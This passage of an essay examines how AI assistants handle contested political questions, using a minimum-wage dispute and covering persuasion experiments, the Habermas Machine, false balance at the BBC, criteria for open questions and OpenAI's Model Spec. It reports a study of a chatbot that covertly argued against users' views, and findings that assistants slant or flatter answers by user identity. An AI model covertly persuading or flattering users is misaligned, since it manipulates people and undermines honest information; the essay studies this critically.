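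This complicates steelmanning, because "the strongest case" can mean the case with the best reasons or the case that persuades the most people. The most persuasive case could be one that buries the organiser in claims about employment, some of them false. A good steelman of the owner's view might instead give the two or three best arguments, with sources the organiser can check. The drawback is that people felt they learned less from the AI that gave slower, shorter answers, but the organiser can always ask for more.

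In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), telling a model to argue for a side made it much more persuasive, while ordinary informational conversations had no detectable effect. An assistant that switches from explaining the minimum wage to arguing against it may therefore start to influence users who only wanted an explanation.

The effects fade, though. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable, so a single conversation is unlikely to convert many organisers permanently.

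Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a setup closer to an everyday assistant that argues back. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points.

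The covert chatbot probably had few chances to argue, since most people don't often discuss economic policy with an assistant. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence that the large persuasive effects seen in experiments have appeared outside them. An assistant that slips objections into ordinary chats is therefore unlikely to change political opinion much.

The assistant would still be wrong to do this covertly. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. An assistant that hides its aim makes its reasons harder to judge, and the experiment suggests that it would gain almost nothing by doing so.

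The open conversation had a large effect, but a change of opinion is a poor measure of whether a steelman has worked. Mill wanted people to understand the opposing case, and they can do that without accepting it. A better test would be to have the organiser write out the owner's case after the conversation, then see whether shop owners can tell that an outsider wrote it.

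## Can an assistant give a neutral synthesis?

An assistant can give a synthesis that people in opposing camps accept as fair, although no answer is neutral in every respect. The question is difficult partly because "neutral" can mean a survey of the reasonable positions, a joint statement that both camps would endorse, or silence about the assistant's own view. An assistant can achieve one of these without the others. For example, it can withhold its opinion of the minimum wage but list four arguments for an increase and only one against.

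### A survey of the reasonable positions

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) calls a model "Overton pluralistic" if it responds to a question with all the reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of policy ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. The paper instead calls an answer correct if people can verify it conclusively, or if the overwhelming majority accept it whatever their background.

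To find the reasonable answers, a developer could survey people, group similar replies, ask more people which groups are reasonable, and drop any group that too few of them call reasonable. On the minimum wage, this might leave a large increase, a gradual increase, a different minimum for each region, and no minimum at all. The assistant would then write one answer that covers all four. A cheaper method is to have a model answer the same question many times and merge the results, but this misses any position the model doesn't produce.

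The two tests of reasonableness can conflict. A popular denial of a settled fact passes the test of public support, but including it would create false balance. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support or certainty each answer has, though they note that models struggle to do this. The results also depend on whom the developer surveys. Few people have a view on prior probabilities, so a survey about how to analyse a drug trial would have to ask statisticians.

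Many assistants already answer political questions this way. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) gave several models 3,000 prompts asking for political opinions. GPT-4o presented a range of viewpoints in 99.3% of its answers, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side in about 21%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet offered a range of viewpoints even on 69% of questions about universal human rights, where the researchers wanted a direct answer. These models are now old, and GPT-4o graded the answers, with only 75% agreement in a human check. The grades also show only whether an answer included several viewpoints, not whether it treated them equally well.

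An organiser who demands a one-sentence answer is more likely to get only one side, because a survey of views needs space. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeated a Washington Post test that limited ChatGPT to 30 words. Without the limit, the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments fell to 62%. It fell to 34% when the other standing instructions, such as to write at a ninth-grade level, were also removed.

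### A statement that both camps would endorse

The best-known attempt to write joint statements with AI is the Habermas Machine, built at Google DeepMind. Its name refers to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe the procedure:

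1. Each member of a small group, usually of five people, privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements that combine these opinions in different ways.
3. A second model reads each person's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings, as in an election, to choose which drafts the group will see.
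5. The members rank these drafts themselves, then privately write criticisms of the winner.
6. The machine drafts revised statements in response. The members rank those too, and finally choose between the best original statement and the best revised one.

The voting rule matters a great deal. A later paper from the same project, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), identifies the Schulze method as one suitable rule. Under this method, a draft that beats every other draft in head-to-head comparisons wins. Suppose three organisers and two shop owners are choosing between a large increase, a gradual increase and no increase. Two organisers rank the large increase first and the gradual one second. The third reverses that order. The owners rank no increase first and the gradual one second. The gradual increase wins because it beats each alternative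 by three votes to two.

But if the third organiser also preferred a large increase, the large increase would win by three votes to two, even though it is both owners' last choice. The machine can therefore choose a statement that one camp rejects. Researchers tried several rules in a predecessor of the Habermas Machine, including one that considered only the most dissatisfied participant. That rule is suited to finding a statement both camps can accept, but it also gives people a reason to exaggerate their objections.

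A total of 5,734 people in the UK took part in the experiments. The table shows the main results.

| What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|
| How often participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's | 56% |
| How often participants preferred the revised statement to the original | 64–68% |
| Change in group agreement after using the machine | about +8 percentage points |
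| Change in group agreement after only reading each other's opinions | no significant change |
| Groups in unanimous agreement, before and after (first of three main samples) | 22.8%, then 38.6% |
| Weight of minority opinions, which made up 29% of a group on average | 29% in original statements, 36% in revised ones |

Group agreement here means the percentage-point gap between a group's two sides on a question. A group that splits 80% to 20% scores 60 points.

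The machine's advantage over human mediators was modest. The mediators had some training and could earn a bonus, but they were not professionals. Their statements were also shorter, averaging 105 words to the machine's 126, although participants still endorsed the machine's more when the researchers allowed for length. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but not significantly fairer as summaries. In an exploratory analysis, groups also came closer together when the human's statement won, so private mediation may matter more than whether a human or a machine does it.

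Giving the minority extra weight did not stop opinions from drifting towards the majority. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of the discussions that began with disagreement, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

Tessler and colleagues repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, who discussed nine questions over three weeks. Support for raising the minimum wage rose from 77% to 85%, though the statistical evidence was marginal. Views on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no sign that bias in the machine's statements caused the shifts. But participants heard no expert testimony, and the machine does not check facts, so the result does not show whether a higher minimum wage would reduce employment.

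Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, calls the main result "underdetermined", since participants might rank a statement highly either because they reasoned their way to common ground or because the machine found wording that nobody minded. The shift in participants' own positions suggests that more than wording was involved, but people can change position without reasoning together. Flechtner proposes a further test, comparing how closely each pair of participants agree on the underlying considerations with how closely they agree on policy. After good deliberation, the two should match better, even if people still disagree about what to do.

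Others object to the goal of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas never wanted people to organise deliberation around consensus. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* says such approaches tend to ignore organised groups competing for power. The organiser and the owner are an example, since a wage increase for one is a cost to the other. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can record a disagreement, and that people may endorse it because they consider the process fair.

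According to MINT Research's *AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argue that participants' trust in the machine may depend on misunderstanding design choices such as the ranking method. As the minimum-wage example shows, a different method can produce a different winner, and few participants are likely to know that.

*Habermolt* (2026) warns of another problem with larger groups: a machine seeking endorsement from many people might write short, bland statements that say little. The organiser and the owner could both endorse "work should pay fairly" and learn nothing from it. One alternative, which the paper attributes to Fish and colleagues, is to choose several statements that represent the group's opinions in proportion, which produces something close to a survey of positions.

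An everyday assistant has a more basic problem, because the opposing camp is usually absent. If the organiser asks for a statement that both sides could sign, the assistant has to guess what owners would accept. Flechtner's evidence suggests that models do this poorly. In 1,980 runs with groups of five AI agents, the agents' initial views were only about a third as diverse as those of people in citizens' assemblies, and the agents rarely defended incompatible positions when they debated. Giving them characters based on real people's survey answers made their views more diverse than the humans', but did not improve their reasoning on Flechtner's test. If an assistant imagines both camps and reports that they agree, the agreement may therefore come from the model rather than from the camps' actual views. Joint statements are more useful when both sides can take part, as in a pay negotiation.

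### Silence about the assistant's own view

Not answering is the easiest form of neutrality to build. A developer can instruct a model not to give opinions on political questions, train it on examples of refusals, or add a filter that detects such questions. The assistant can then refuse, or give related information without answering. Fisher and colleagues describe a user who asks what share of a budget should go to schools. The assistant might avoid the question by saying that the current share is 30%, but some users would take this as an endorsement of 30%. A refusal is clearer but less useful, and refusing one side's questions more often than the other's is a bias.

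An assistant can also influence people without giving an opinion. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a Yale study in which people read summaries of historical events that chatbots had written in response to simple questions. The summaries were factually accurate, but they subtly shifted readers' social and political opinions. An assistant that withholds its view therefore still needs to select facts fairly. Withholding its view could even make a slanted selection harder to notice, because a user who knows an adviser's opinion can at least look for what the adviser left out.

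### The argument that neutrality is impossible

Fisher and colleagues argue that an assistant can't avoid taking some position on a political topic. Anyone who summarises the minimum-wage debate has to decide which positions to include, what to call them and which to put first. Choosing a moderate increase as the middle ground also takes a position, which people on both sides may reject. Even the idea of neutrality favours values such as tolerance, which some camps don't share. Doing nothing can help whichever side is already stronger. They add that training data and human raters have biases, and that a model that is balanced on average may still be biased in a particular answer.

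They reply that assistants can still approximate neutrality. They quote the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and propose eight techniques. Four apply to single answers: refusing, avoiding the question, presenting all reasonable viewpoints, and labelling an answer's bias. Three apply to a whole system: treating all users alike, mirroring each user's bias, and publishing the system's biases. The last is to have a variety of systems with different biases, so that people can compare them.

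This reply is partly convincing, because some referees are clearly fairer than others even though none is perfectly fair. But degrees of neutrality need a common standard, and the eight techniques don't share one. Mirroring each user's bias, which the paper calls "reflective neutrality", is the opposite of treating all users alike. It is accommodation rather than neutrality, and the paper acknowledges that it could reinforce people's biases.

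A workable standard can compare two answers without defining perfect neutrality. One answer is more neutral than another if it changes less when the user's camp changes, and if members of opposing camps both find it less slanted. Someone may still object to the order of the arguments or a particular word, which the assistant can often fix. An answer that meets this standard may still be false, because two camps can be satisfied with the same mistake.

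### What users see as neutral

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) asked Americans to judge the slant of answers to 30 political questions. In total, 10,007 people made 180,126 evaluations, comparing answers from 24 models head to head (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025). Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views, although Republicans saw a stronger slant.

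*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes two AI answers about the death penalty. One was that the United States should abolish it because life is always valuable and the penalty allows no second chance. This answer didn't mention victims' families or possible deterrence, and people saw it as left-leaning. The other came from a Google model that the researchers had told to be neutral. It gave strong arguments on both sides and described the states as still divided.

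A simple instruction to be neutral made answers seem significantly less left-leaning, particularly to Republicans. People also considered the neutral answers higher in quality and were more likely to trust them. Hall reports in *AI's Political Architecture* that Democrats, Republicans and independents all preferred neutral answers in a later round of the research. Even Democrats saw a left-wing slant in three of the five major models. People rated Grok furthest left, though its owner, Elon Musk, has campaigned against "woke" AI.

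It is less clear why the instruction worked. Neutral answers were more likely to contain words such as "balance", "careful" and "complex". The death penalty example suggests that some also included better arguments for both sides. But an assistant might sound fairer just by adding "this is a complex issue" to a one-sided answer. Researchers could separate the two effects by keeping the arguments the same and changing only the cautious wording.

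Hall also warns that people may see a true answer as slanted and a false one as neutral, and that neutral answers can favour the status quo. The study mostly concerned questions that depend on values, so its results may not apply to a dispute about job losses, let alone one about statistical methods.

Balanced answers can change minds too. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) describes a study in which 83 people talked to a chatbot that was balanced, always disagreed with them or always agreed. About 31% changed their opinion after talking to the balanced chatbot, compared with 59% for the disagreeing one and 33% for the agreeing one. Only the difference between the balanced and disagreeing chatbots was statistically significant. These changes aren't necessarily a sign of bias, since people may have heard a good argument for the first time.

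### The midpoint and the missing camps

The midpoint between two camps' positions is not especially likely to be true. Suppose organisers say that a wage increase would eliminate no jobs, and owners say it would eliminate 10% of them. The midpoint is 5%. If the owners start saying 20%, the midpoint doubles to 10%, although nobody has learned anything. A survey can avoid this problem by reporting what studies have found and how uncertain those findings are. A joint statement is more vulnerable because it draws on the group's own opinions. By one measure, 96% of the Habermas Machine's statements fell within the range of those opinions, so if everyone in a group is wrong in the same direction, the statement probably will be too.

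A list of camps may also be out of date or apply to only one country. For example, one of the questions prepared for the Habermas Machine was whether to privatise the National Health Service. An assistant that relied on an American summary of the healthcare debate would misdescribe this dispute to a British user, because the American debate starts from different positions. New camps can form after a model's training data ends. An assistant can reduce these errors by searching for recent sources and saying which country and period its summary covers. It should also ask where the user lives if the answer depends on it.

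A synthesis can easily leave out small camps. If a developer drops every position with less than 10% support, a camp with 5% is excluded, however good its arguments are. Models also tend to simplify the camps they do include. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) found that when models answer as members of a social group, they consistently overestimate how common the group's main opinion is and may omit its minority views. A summary of what shop owners think could therefore leave out owners who support a higher minimum wage.

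The Habermas Machine gives minorities extra weight, but this is only partly reassuring. One person in a group of five is 20% of the group, so the experiments can't show what would happen to a camp that is 2% of the population. An assistant could instead select positions partly for the quality of their arguments and say roughly how many people hold each one. For example, it could present an economic theory that few economists accept as a serious minority view, without implying that the profession is evenly split.

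### Millions of similar summaries

If millions of people read similar summaries, their opinions might become more alike. There is good evidence that the summaries are similar. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) describes research by Jiang and colleagues in which different models gave strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions, which they call the "Artificial Hivemind" effect. John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times tested the most widely used chatbots with data on people's political beliefs. In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, he reports that all of them nudged people away from the most extreme positions and towards the views of experts.

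Evidence that opinions are converging is weaker. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compared 4,088 conversations between people and language models with earlier deliberative polls, in which people discuss an issue after reading balanced information. Opinions changed in similar ways in both, but the gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed only in the polls. Assistants that accommodate their users could also push opinions apart, as Bisbee and colleagues fear.

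A simulation in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) suggests that a neutral assistant's effect depends on the group. In groups with varied opinions, a neutral assistant that knew nothing about the members changed the outcome least, while a personalised assistant had the strongest effect overall. In groups whose members already thought alike, a neutral assistant pulled opinions away from the extremes. The simulated people were language models, so these results only suggest what researchers might look for in real groups.

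Some convergence would be welcome. If the organiser and the owner both learn the results of the best studies on job losses, their estimates should move closer together. It would be more worrying if every assistant left out the same argument, because users couldn't discover the omission by asking another assistant. Fisher and colleagues hope that a variety of systems with different biases could provide balance, but they acknowledge that most current models lean the same way. Until that changes, an assistant can link to each camp's own writing so that users can check its summary against the original arguments.

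## When should the assistant say which camp is right?

When the evidence has settled a question, the assistant should say which camp is right, whoever is asking. It should not extend that verdict to related questions that are still open or that depend on values. Deciding what counts as settled is difficult because the losing camp often distrusts the experts. Even a correct verdict does little good if the user has stopped trusting the assistant.

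### False balance at the BBC

False balance, or treating a settled question as if both sides had equal support, is often well-intentioned. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) explains that journalists present both sides so that audiences can decide for themselves. This is reasonable for opinions but misleading when one side is wrong about a fact.

The BBC radio programme *Today* made two such mistakes with the same guest. In February 2014, during severe floods in the UK, it invited the climate scientist Sir Brian Hoskins and Lord Lawson, a former chancellor who had founded a climate-sceptic lobby group, to discuss whether climate change was involved. According to *BBC upholds complaint over Today Programme Nigel Lawson interview* (Pidcock, 2014), the programme first defended the item by saying that both men had had a chance to state their case and counter errors. The BBC's complaints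 unit disagreed, because the discussion had implied that Lawson's views on climate science were "on an equal footing" with those of Hoskins.

In August 2017, *Today* interviewed Lawson alone, mainly about the economics of renewable energy. He said that according to official figures the world had cooled slightly over the previous ten years, and the presenter called this "an argument on both sides". Ofcom (2018), the UK's broadcasting regulator, found that the programme had broken its accuracy rule. The BBC argued that because no scientist appeared beside Lawson this time, listeners had no reason to think the two views were equal. Ofcom objected that neither introduction, in 2014 or 2017, had made clear that Lawson held a minority view on the science, and that two false statements had gone unchallenged in 2017. It accepted what he had said about energy costs and subsidies.

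An assistant can make the same mistake without giving both sides equal space. If it reports that "some people say" the world is cooling and then moves on, the user may reasonably assume the question is open. It should correct the claim in the same answer. The BBC discussed Lawson's errors the next day, but at 06:50 rather than around 08:30, and Ofcom noted that people who had heard the interview might miss the correction.

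The Lawson interview also shows why an assistant should judge claims instead of speakers, since Lawson was wrong about temperatures but had an arguable position on subsidies. The BBC later gave its staff similar advice, which Hickman (2018) published in *BBC issues internal guidance on how to report climate change*. The BBC told journalists that they did not need a "denier" to balance a discussion of whether climate change is happening, just as they would not need someone to deny last Saturday's football result. But it said sceptics might belong in a debate about how fast the climate will change or what governments should do.

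Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, tested three small, older models on climate change, vaccines and evolution, and none switched to false balance when the user sounded sceptical. On climate, Llama 3.1 8B used about three times as much language asserting the scientific consensus when the user was strongly sceptical. On vaccines, though, its rebuttals of myths became slightly weaker. Over five increasingly hostile turns about climate, it became less firm in stating facts and firmer in correcting myths. Cheon's main measure counted certain kinds of wording, so these results reflect emphasis more than accuracy.

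### Three tests of an open question

Teachers face a similar decision about when to persuade pupils of an answer and when only to explain the arguments. *Reading Task*, Aldridge's (2026) guide to the work of the philosopher Michael Hand, describes three ways to decide.

Under the behavioural criterion, a question is open if people disagree about it. Hand rejects this criterion because it would make the shape of the earth an open question, since some people still think the earth is flat. Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy defend a narrower version for politics, which counts a question as open if it is actively debated in settings such as elections, legislatures and courts.

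Under the political criterion, a moral question is open if the state's public values, such as its commitment to basic rights, neither support nor condemn either answer. Hand thinks this is a sensible limit on what a state may force people to do, but a poor limit on what schools may teach. For example, the state shouldn't force people to eat well, but schools can encourage it.

Hand prefers the epistemic criterion, under which a question is open only if people can rationally defend more than one answer. In *Moral education in the community of inquiry*, he gives whether cheating is wrong as an example of a settled question, and whether eating meat is wrong as an example of an open one. He argues that presenting a settled matter as open is "tantamount to deception". Teaching it as settled isn't indoctrination if the teacher persuades students with evidence and arguments. But evidence can't reliably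 bring everyone to the same answer on an open question, so a teacher who wants them all to agree has to use pressure or manipulation.

The table applies the three criteria to questions that someone might ask an assistant.

| Question | Behavioural criterion | Political criterion | Epistemic criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have humans caused most of the recent warming? | Open | Does not apply to a question of fact | Settled |
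| Should people eat healthily? | Mostly settled | Open | Settled |
| Is it wrong to eat meat? | Open | Open | Open |
| Are homosexual acts wrong? | Open | Philosophers disagree | Settled, according to Hand: they are not |
| Should the analysis of a drug trial use a prior? | Open among statisticians | Does not apply | Open |

An assistant that followed the behavioural criterion would stay neutral about global warming wherever enough people denied that humans contribute to it, and a camp could reopen any question by recruiting more members. The political criterion can't resolve disputes about facts, and an assistant with users in many countries would have to choose whose public values to apply. Some liberal philosophers would have schools teach only what politically reasonable citizens can accept. Tillson (2023) argues in *On Deciding The Aims and Content of Public Schooling* that this limit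 either has absurd consequences or undermines itself.

The epistemic criterion suits an assistant best, but someone has to decide which views are rational. Sowey and Lockrobin, replying to Hand, warn that teachers may mistake a controversial moral standard for a settled one. A teacher who does this misleads one class, while an assistant could mislead millions of people. The question about homosexuality shows how hard the criterion is to apply. Hand examines three arguments that homosexual acts are wrong and concludes that none is rationally defensible, but many religious conservatives would say that he has misjudged their case. (In *Revisited* (2026), Hand responds to objections and still defends the criterion.)

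Tillson's *When to teach for belief* (2017) rejects Hand's two main arguments but keeps the criterion for "momentous" propositions, those on which a false belief could have serious consequences. On this view, an assistant should correct a parent who believes a vaccine myth, even if the parent asked about something else. It could overlook a harmless mistake about who founded a school of economics.

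An assistant could also take a middle course between persuading users and staying silent by saying which side of an open question seems stronger, as long as it presents this as a judgment. Warnick and Spencer Smith (2014) propose a similar approach for teachers, called "soft-directive" teaching, in *The Controversy Over Controversies*. According to Tillson, they think teachers may share their own views on unsettled topics. Tillson adds that "I believe this" puts less pressure on the listener than "this is true".

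Hand distinguishes the two kinds of teaching by whether the teacher intends to persuade. Tillson objects that two teachers could then do exactly the same thing and only one would be at fault. This is a bigger problem for an assistant, because users see only its answers. Tillson also suggests asking what a teacher may mark as incorrect, which is a more practical test for developers. If the union organiser asks an assistant to check a leaflet, it should mark "no study has ever found job losses" as an error, but not "the raise is worth the risk".

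### When a camp distrusts the experts

One way to identify settled questions is to check whether experts agree. Education Next's *On Teaching Controversy* reviews a book that distinguishes issues that divide only the public, such as evolution, from those that also divide experts. According to the book, teachers should not be neutral about the first kind, and should teach respect for the experts' judgments and for how they reach them.

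This advice is harder to follow when the user thinks the experts belong to the opposing camp. Tillson describes two rational ways to persuade someone. One is to appeal to an authority the person recognises, and the other is to present all the relevant evidence with sound arguments. If the user doesn't recognise the authority, only the second is left, so the assistant should explain how scientists measured the warming, how they ruled out the sun as its main cause, and what results would have changed their minds.

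The user's distrust may also be partly reasonable. Javdani and Chang found that economists' agreement with a statement depended on whose name was on it, so economists who agree have not all judged the statement independently. A consensus deserves more confidence when different methods lead to the same result and when people who would have preferred another answer accept it. The consensus must also be about something the experts study. Climate scientists can estimate how much warming a given level of emissions will cause, but they have no special authority on who should pay to reduce it.

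Good evidence alone may not persuade people who see expert agreement as proof of a plot. In *Of Conspiracy and Controversy*, Bezalel argues that the epistemic criterion is necessary but not sufficient for teaching about conspiracy theories, and that teachers should also draw on virtue theory.

### What a reputation for bias costs

An assistant that people consider biased is less able to correct them. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested this with 2,144 Americans, each of whom held at least one of six beliefs that conflict with mainstream academic economics, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that every job an immigrant takes means one less for a US citizen. ChatGPT, running GPT-4.1, tried to change each person's mind over three exchanges, with instructions to be persuasive but not to make up evidence.

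Before the conversation, the researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. One received no message. Another read a general caution that AI can be biased and is not a definitive source on contested issues. A third read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The fourth read the same warning and also saw true facts and a photograph suggesting that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, favoured that party.

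Without a message, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the shorter partisan warning, which made ChatGPT 23% less persuasive, and by 0.86 points after the longer one, which made it 28% less persuasive. The share of people who completely reversed their view was 34.4% without a message and 22.1% after the longer warning. The general caution had no detectable effect.

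People who read the longer warning wrote and argued more, so they had not lost interest in the conversation. The effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans.

The experiment covered one short conversation with one model, and it treated mainstream economics as the correct answer throughout. Some of the six beliefs are not simply factual errors. For example, the belief that the federal government should cut spending when it has financial difficulties, as a household must, is partly a judgment about what governments ought to do.

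The results suggest that a verdict against a camp, even if accurate, may lose the assistant the trust it needs to correct that camp on other matters. Suppose that members of a camp are wrong about three settled questions, and that a single unwelcome verdict does as much damage as the longer warning. An assistant that answers all three plainly changes about 22 minds in 100 on each, or 66 in total. It does slightly better if it avoids the most sensitive question and keeps its reputation, changing about 34 on each of the other two, or 69 in total. With only two questions, it would change more minds by answering both plainly (44) than by avoiding one (34).

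This calculation probably makes silence look better than it is. ChatGPT contradicted everyone in the experiment, and about a third of those who had received no warning still reversed their view. The damage came from a message about bias, which politicians can spread whatever the assistant says. Staying silent would also reward the camps that complain most and leave their members misinformed about the question it avoided. The assistant would protect its reputation better by keeping its verdicts narrow, showing the evidence and correcting both camps by the same standard. The experiment did not test this approach, but general candour about an AI's fallibility did no measurable harm in it.

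### The minimum-wage question in full

The union organiser and the shop owner both ask whether a higher minimum wage would help low-paid workers. Parts of this question have clear answers.

A minimum wage increase raises hourly pay for people who earn less than the new minimum and keep their jobs, but David Powell's research suggests that it does not always raise household income.

The effect of minimum wage increases on jobs is still open, since Cengiz and colleagues reached a different conclusion from Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez using the same data. The size of the increase also matters. Those that Cengiz and colleagues studied set minimums between 37% and 59% of the median wage, so their result is only limited evidence about the effect of much higher minimums.

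Employers can also cut hours without dismissing anyone. Jardim and colleagues studied Seattle, which raised its minimum wage to as much as $13 in 2016. Low-paid workers were as likely to stay employed as similar workers elsewhere in the state, but they worked fewer hours, especially if they had little experience. Businesses also hired fewer new people into low-wage jobs. This is good evidence that hours can fall, but other places may respond differently.

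Customers pay part of the cost of a higher minimum wage. When San Jose raised its minimum by 25% in 2013, Allegretto and Reich compared restaurant menus inside and outside the city and found that prices rose by about 1.45%, or 29 cents on a $20 meal. Low-paid workers are customers too, so higher prices offset a little of what they gain.

The remaining question is whose gains and losses should count most. In 2021, the US Congressional Budget Office estimated that raising the federal minimum wage to $15 by 2025 would increase pay for 17 million workers, eliminate 1.4 million jobs and lift 900,000 people out of poverty. People who accept all three estimates could still disagree about the increase. About 12 workers would get a raise for every job lost, but losing a job hurts one person much more than a raise helps another. Employers' profits matter to whether the policy is good overall, but not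 to whether it helps low-paid workers.

The assistant could give both users this answer:

> A modest increase, to a minimum of no more than a little over half of what a typical local worker earns, would raise hourly pay for most low-paid workers, but some could lose hours or jobs. Economists disagree about how many jobs such increases eliminate, with some studies finding almost no losses and others finding significant ones. Much higher minimums are riskier. One study estimated that California's $20 minimum for fast-food chains cut jobs there by 2.7%, or about 18,000. Prices usually rise a little too. Whether an increase is worth it depends partly on how you weigh higher pay for many people against lost work for a few.

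This answer gives a verdict on hourly pay, reports a disagreement about jobs, and leaves the user to weigh the two. It gives the California estimate as both a percentage and a number of jobs.

The assistant can be brisk with the organiser and chatty with the owner, and it can follow its answer with different advice. It might suggest that the organiser, if bargaining for the new minimum, ask for guaranteed hours as well, and that the owner start by working out how many staff earn less than that minimum. But it should not call the same job losses "tiny" for the organiser and "serious" for the owner.

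### Extinction, present harms and the assistant's maker

The dispute over whether fear of extinction from AI distracts from present harms also involves several questions. One is whether people who hear about extinction care less about problems such as discrimination. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in survey experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025. Reading about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. An assistant can therefore say that this form of the claim has little support. Hoes and Gilardi did not test whether talk of extinction diverts research money or lawmakers' time, which is a large part of the critics' complaint. The likelihood of extinction remains an open question, and how to weigh it against harm to people now is partly a question of values.

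This dispute differs from the one about the minimum wage because the company that built the assistant has a stake in it. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Warnings of extinction can help these companies by making their products seem powerful, or by encouraging rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. The warnings can also hurt the companies by building support for a halt to development. Attention to present harms can bring lawsuits and stricter rules. A company could therefore benefit from an assistant that favors either camp, and users can't easily tell whether training has made it do so. Asking a rival company's assistant is only a partial check, because the rival also sells AI.

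The BBC's guidance told journalists to make clear which organisation a guest represents and, potentially, who funds it. An assistant can do the same in one sentence, such as "The company that made me sells AI and has an interest in this debate." This might make its answer less persuasive, as the warning that mentioned Altman did. But people are right to be more careful with a source that has something to gain. The assistant can help them judge its answer by citing research its maker did not fund and linking to the maker's critics.

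## What do developers and governments ask of assistants?

Developers mostly ask their assistants to give balanced information on contested questions, to keep the facts the same for everyone, and to argue for either side on request. They are less clear about when an assistant should give its own view or raise an objection nobody asked for. The US government, as a large customer, also requires the models it buys to be truthful and ideologically neutral, but critics doubt that a government can judge neutrality fairly.

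### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec, a long set of instructions with examples of good and bad answers. OpenAI released the newest version on 29 October 2026 with *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. It groups the rules under five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found it similar to the previous version in philosophy and in practice. The clauses in the table are from the October 2025 edition, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025).

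| Rule | What it asks of the assistant | What can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Assume an objective point of view | Describe significant views fairly, with the strongest arguments for each | An explicit instruction from the user or developer |
| Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum | Argue for one side when asked | An explicit instruction from the user or developer |
| Don't be sycophantic | Keep the facts the same however the user phrases the question, and don't change stance just to agree | An explicit instruction from the user or developer |
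| Do not lie | Make no false statements, and don't withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding | An explicit instruction from the user or developer |
| No topic is off limits | Don't avoid a topic only because it is controversial | Context alone |

A "developer" here is a company that builds a product on OpenAI's models. The last column especially matters for camps. If a union organiser writes "give me only the union's side", the assistant should follow that explicit instruction. If it merely remembers that the user works for a union, it has no such instruction and should still answer from an objective point of view. OpenAI also says that in its own consumer products, personalisation should never override any of the rules above the lowest level, which are the first four in the table. By this standard, many of the shifts researchers have found in identity-swap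 tests break the rules.

The rule on sycophancy has a gap, though. It separates objective questions, where the facts should not vary, from subjective ones, where the assistant should explain its assumptions. The minimum-wage question is both, and an assistant can slant its answer towards either camp by choosing which true points to include. OpenAI forbids selective emphasis only when the assistant uses it to pursue its own agenda, so the ban does not cover an assistant that flatters the organiser and serves the organiser's agenda instead. The rule against lying probably covers this case better, because it forbids omissions that would materially change what the user believes.

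OpenAI says that on moral questions such as euthanasia, the assistant should give context and take no stance, unless the question concerns a fundamental violation of human rights, such as slavery. On factual questions, it should emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. When a topic has several sides, it should give each one attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". Acceptance and evidence conflict when a view is popular but poorly supported. OpenAI does not say which takes priority, although it warns against "false neutrality" where there is no valid opposing view.

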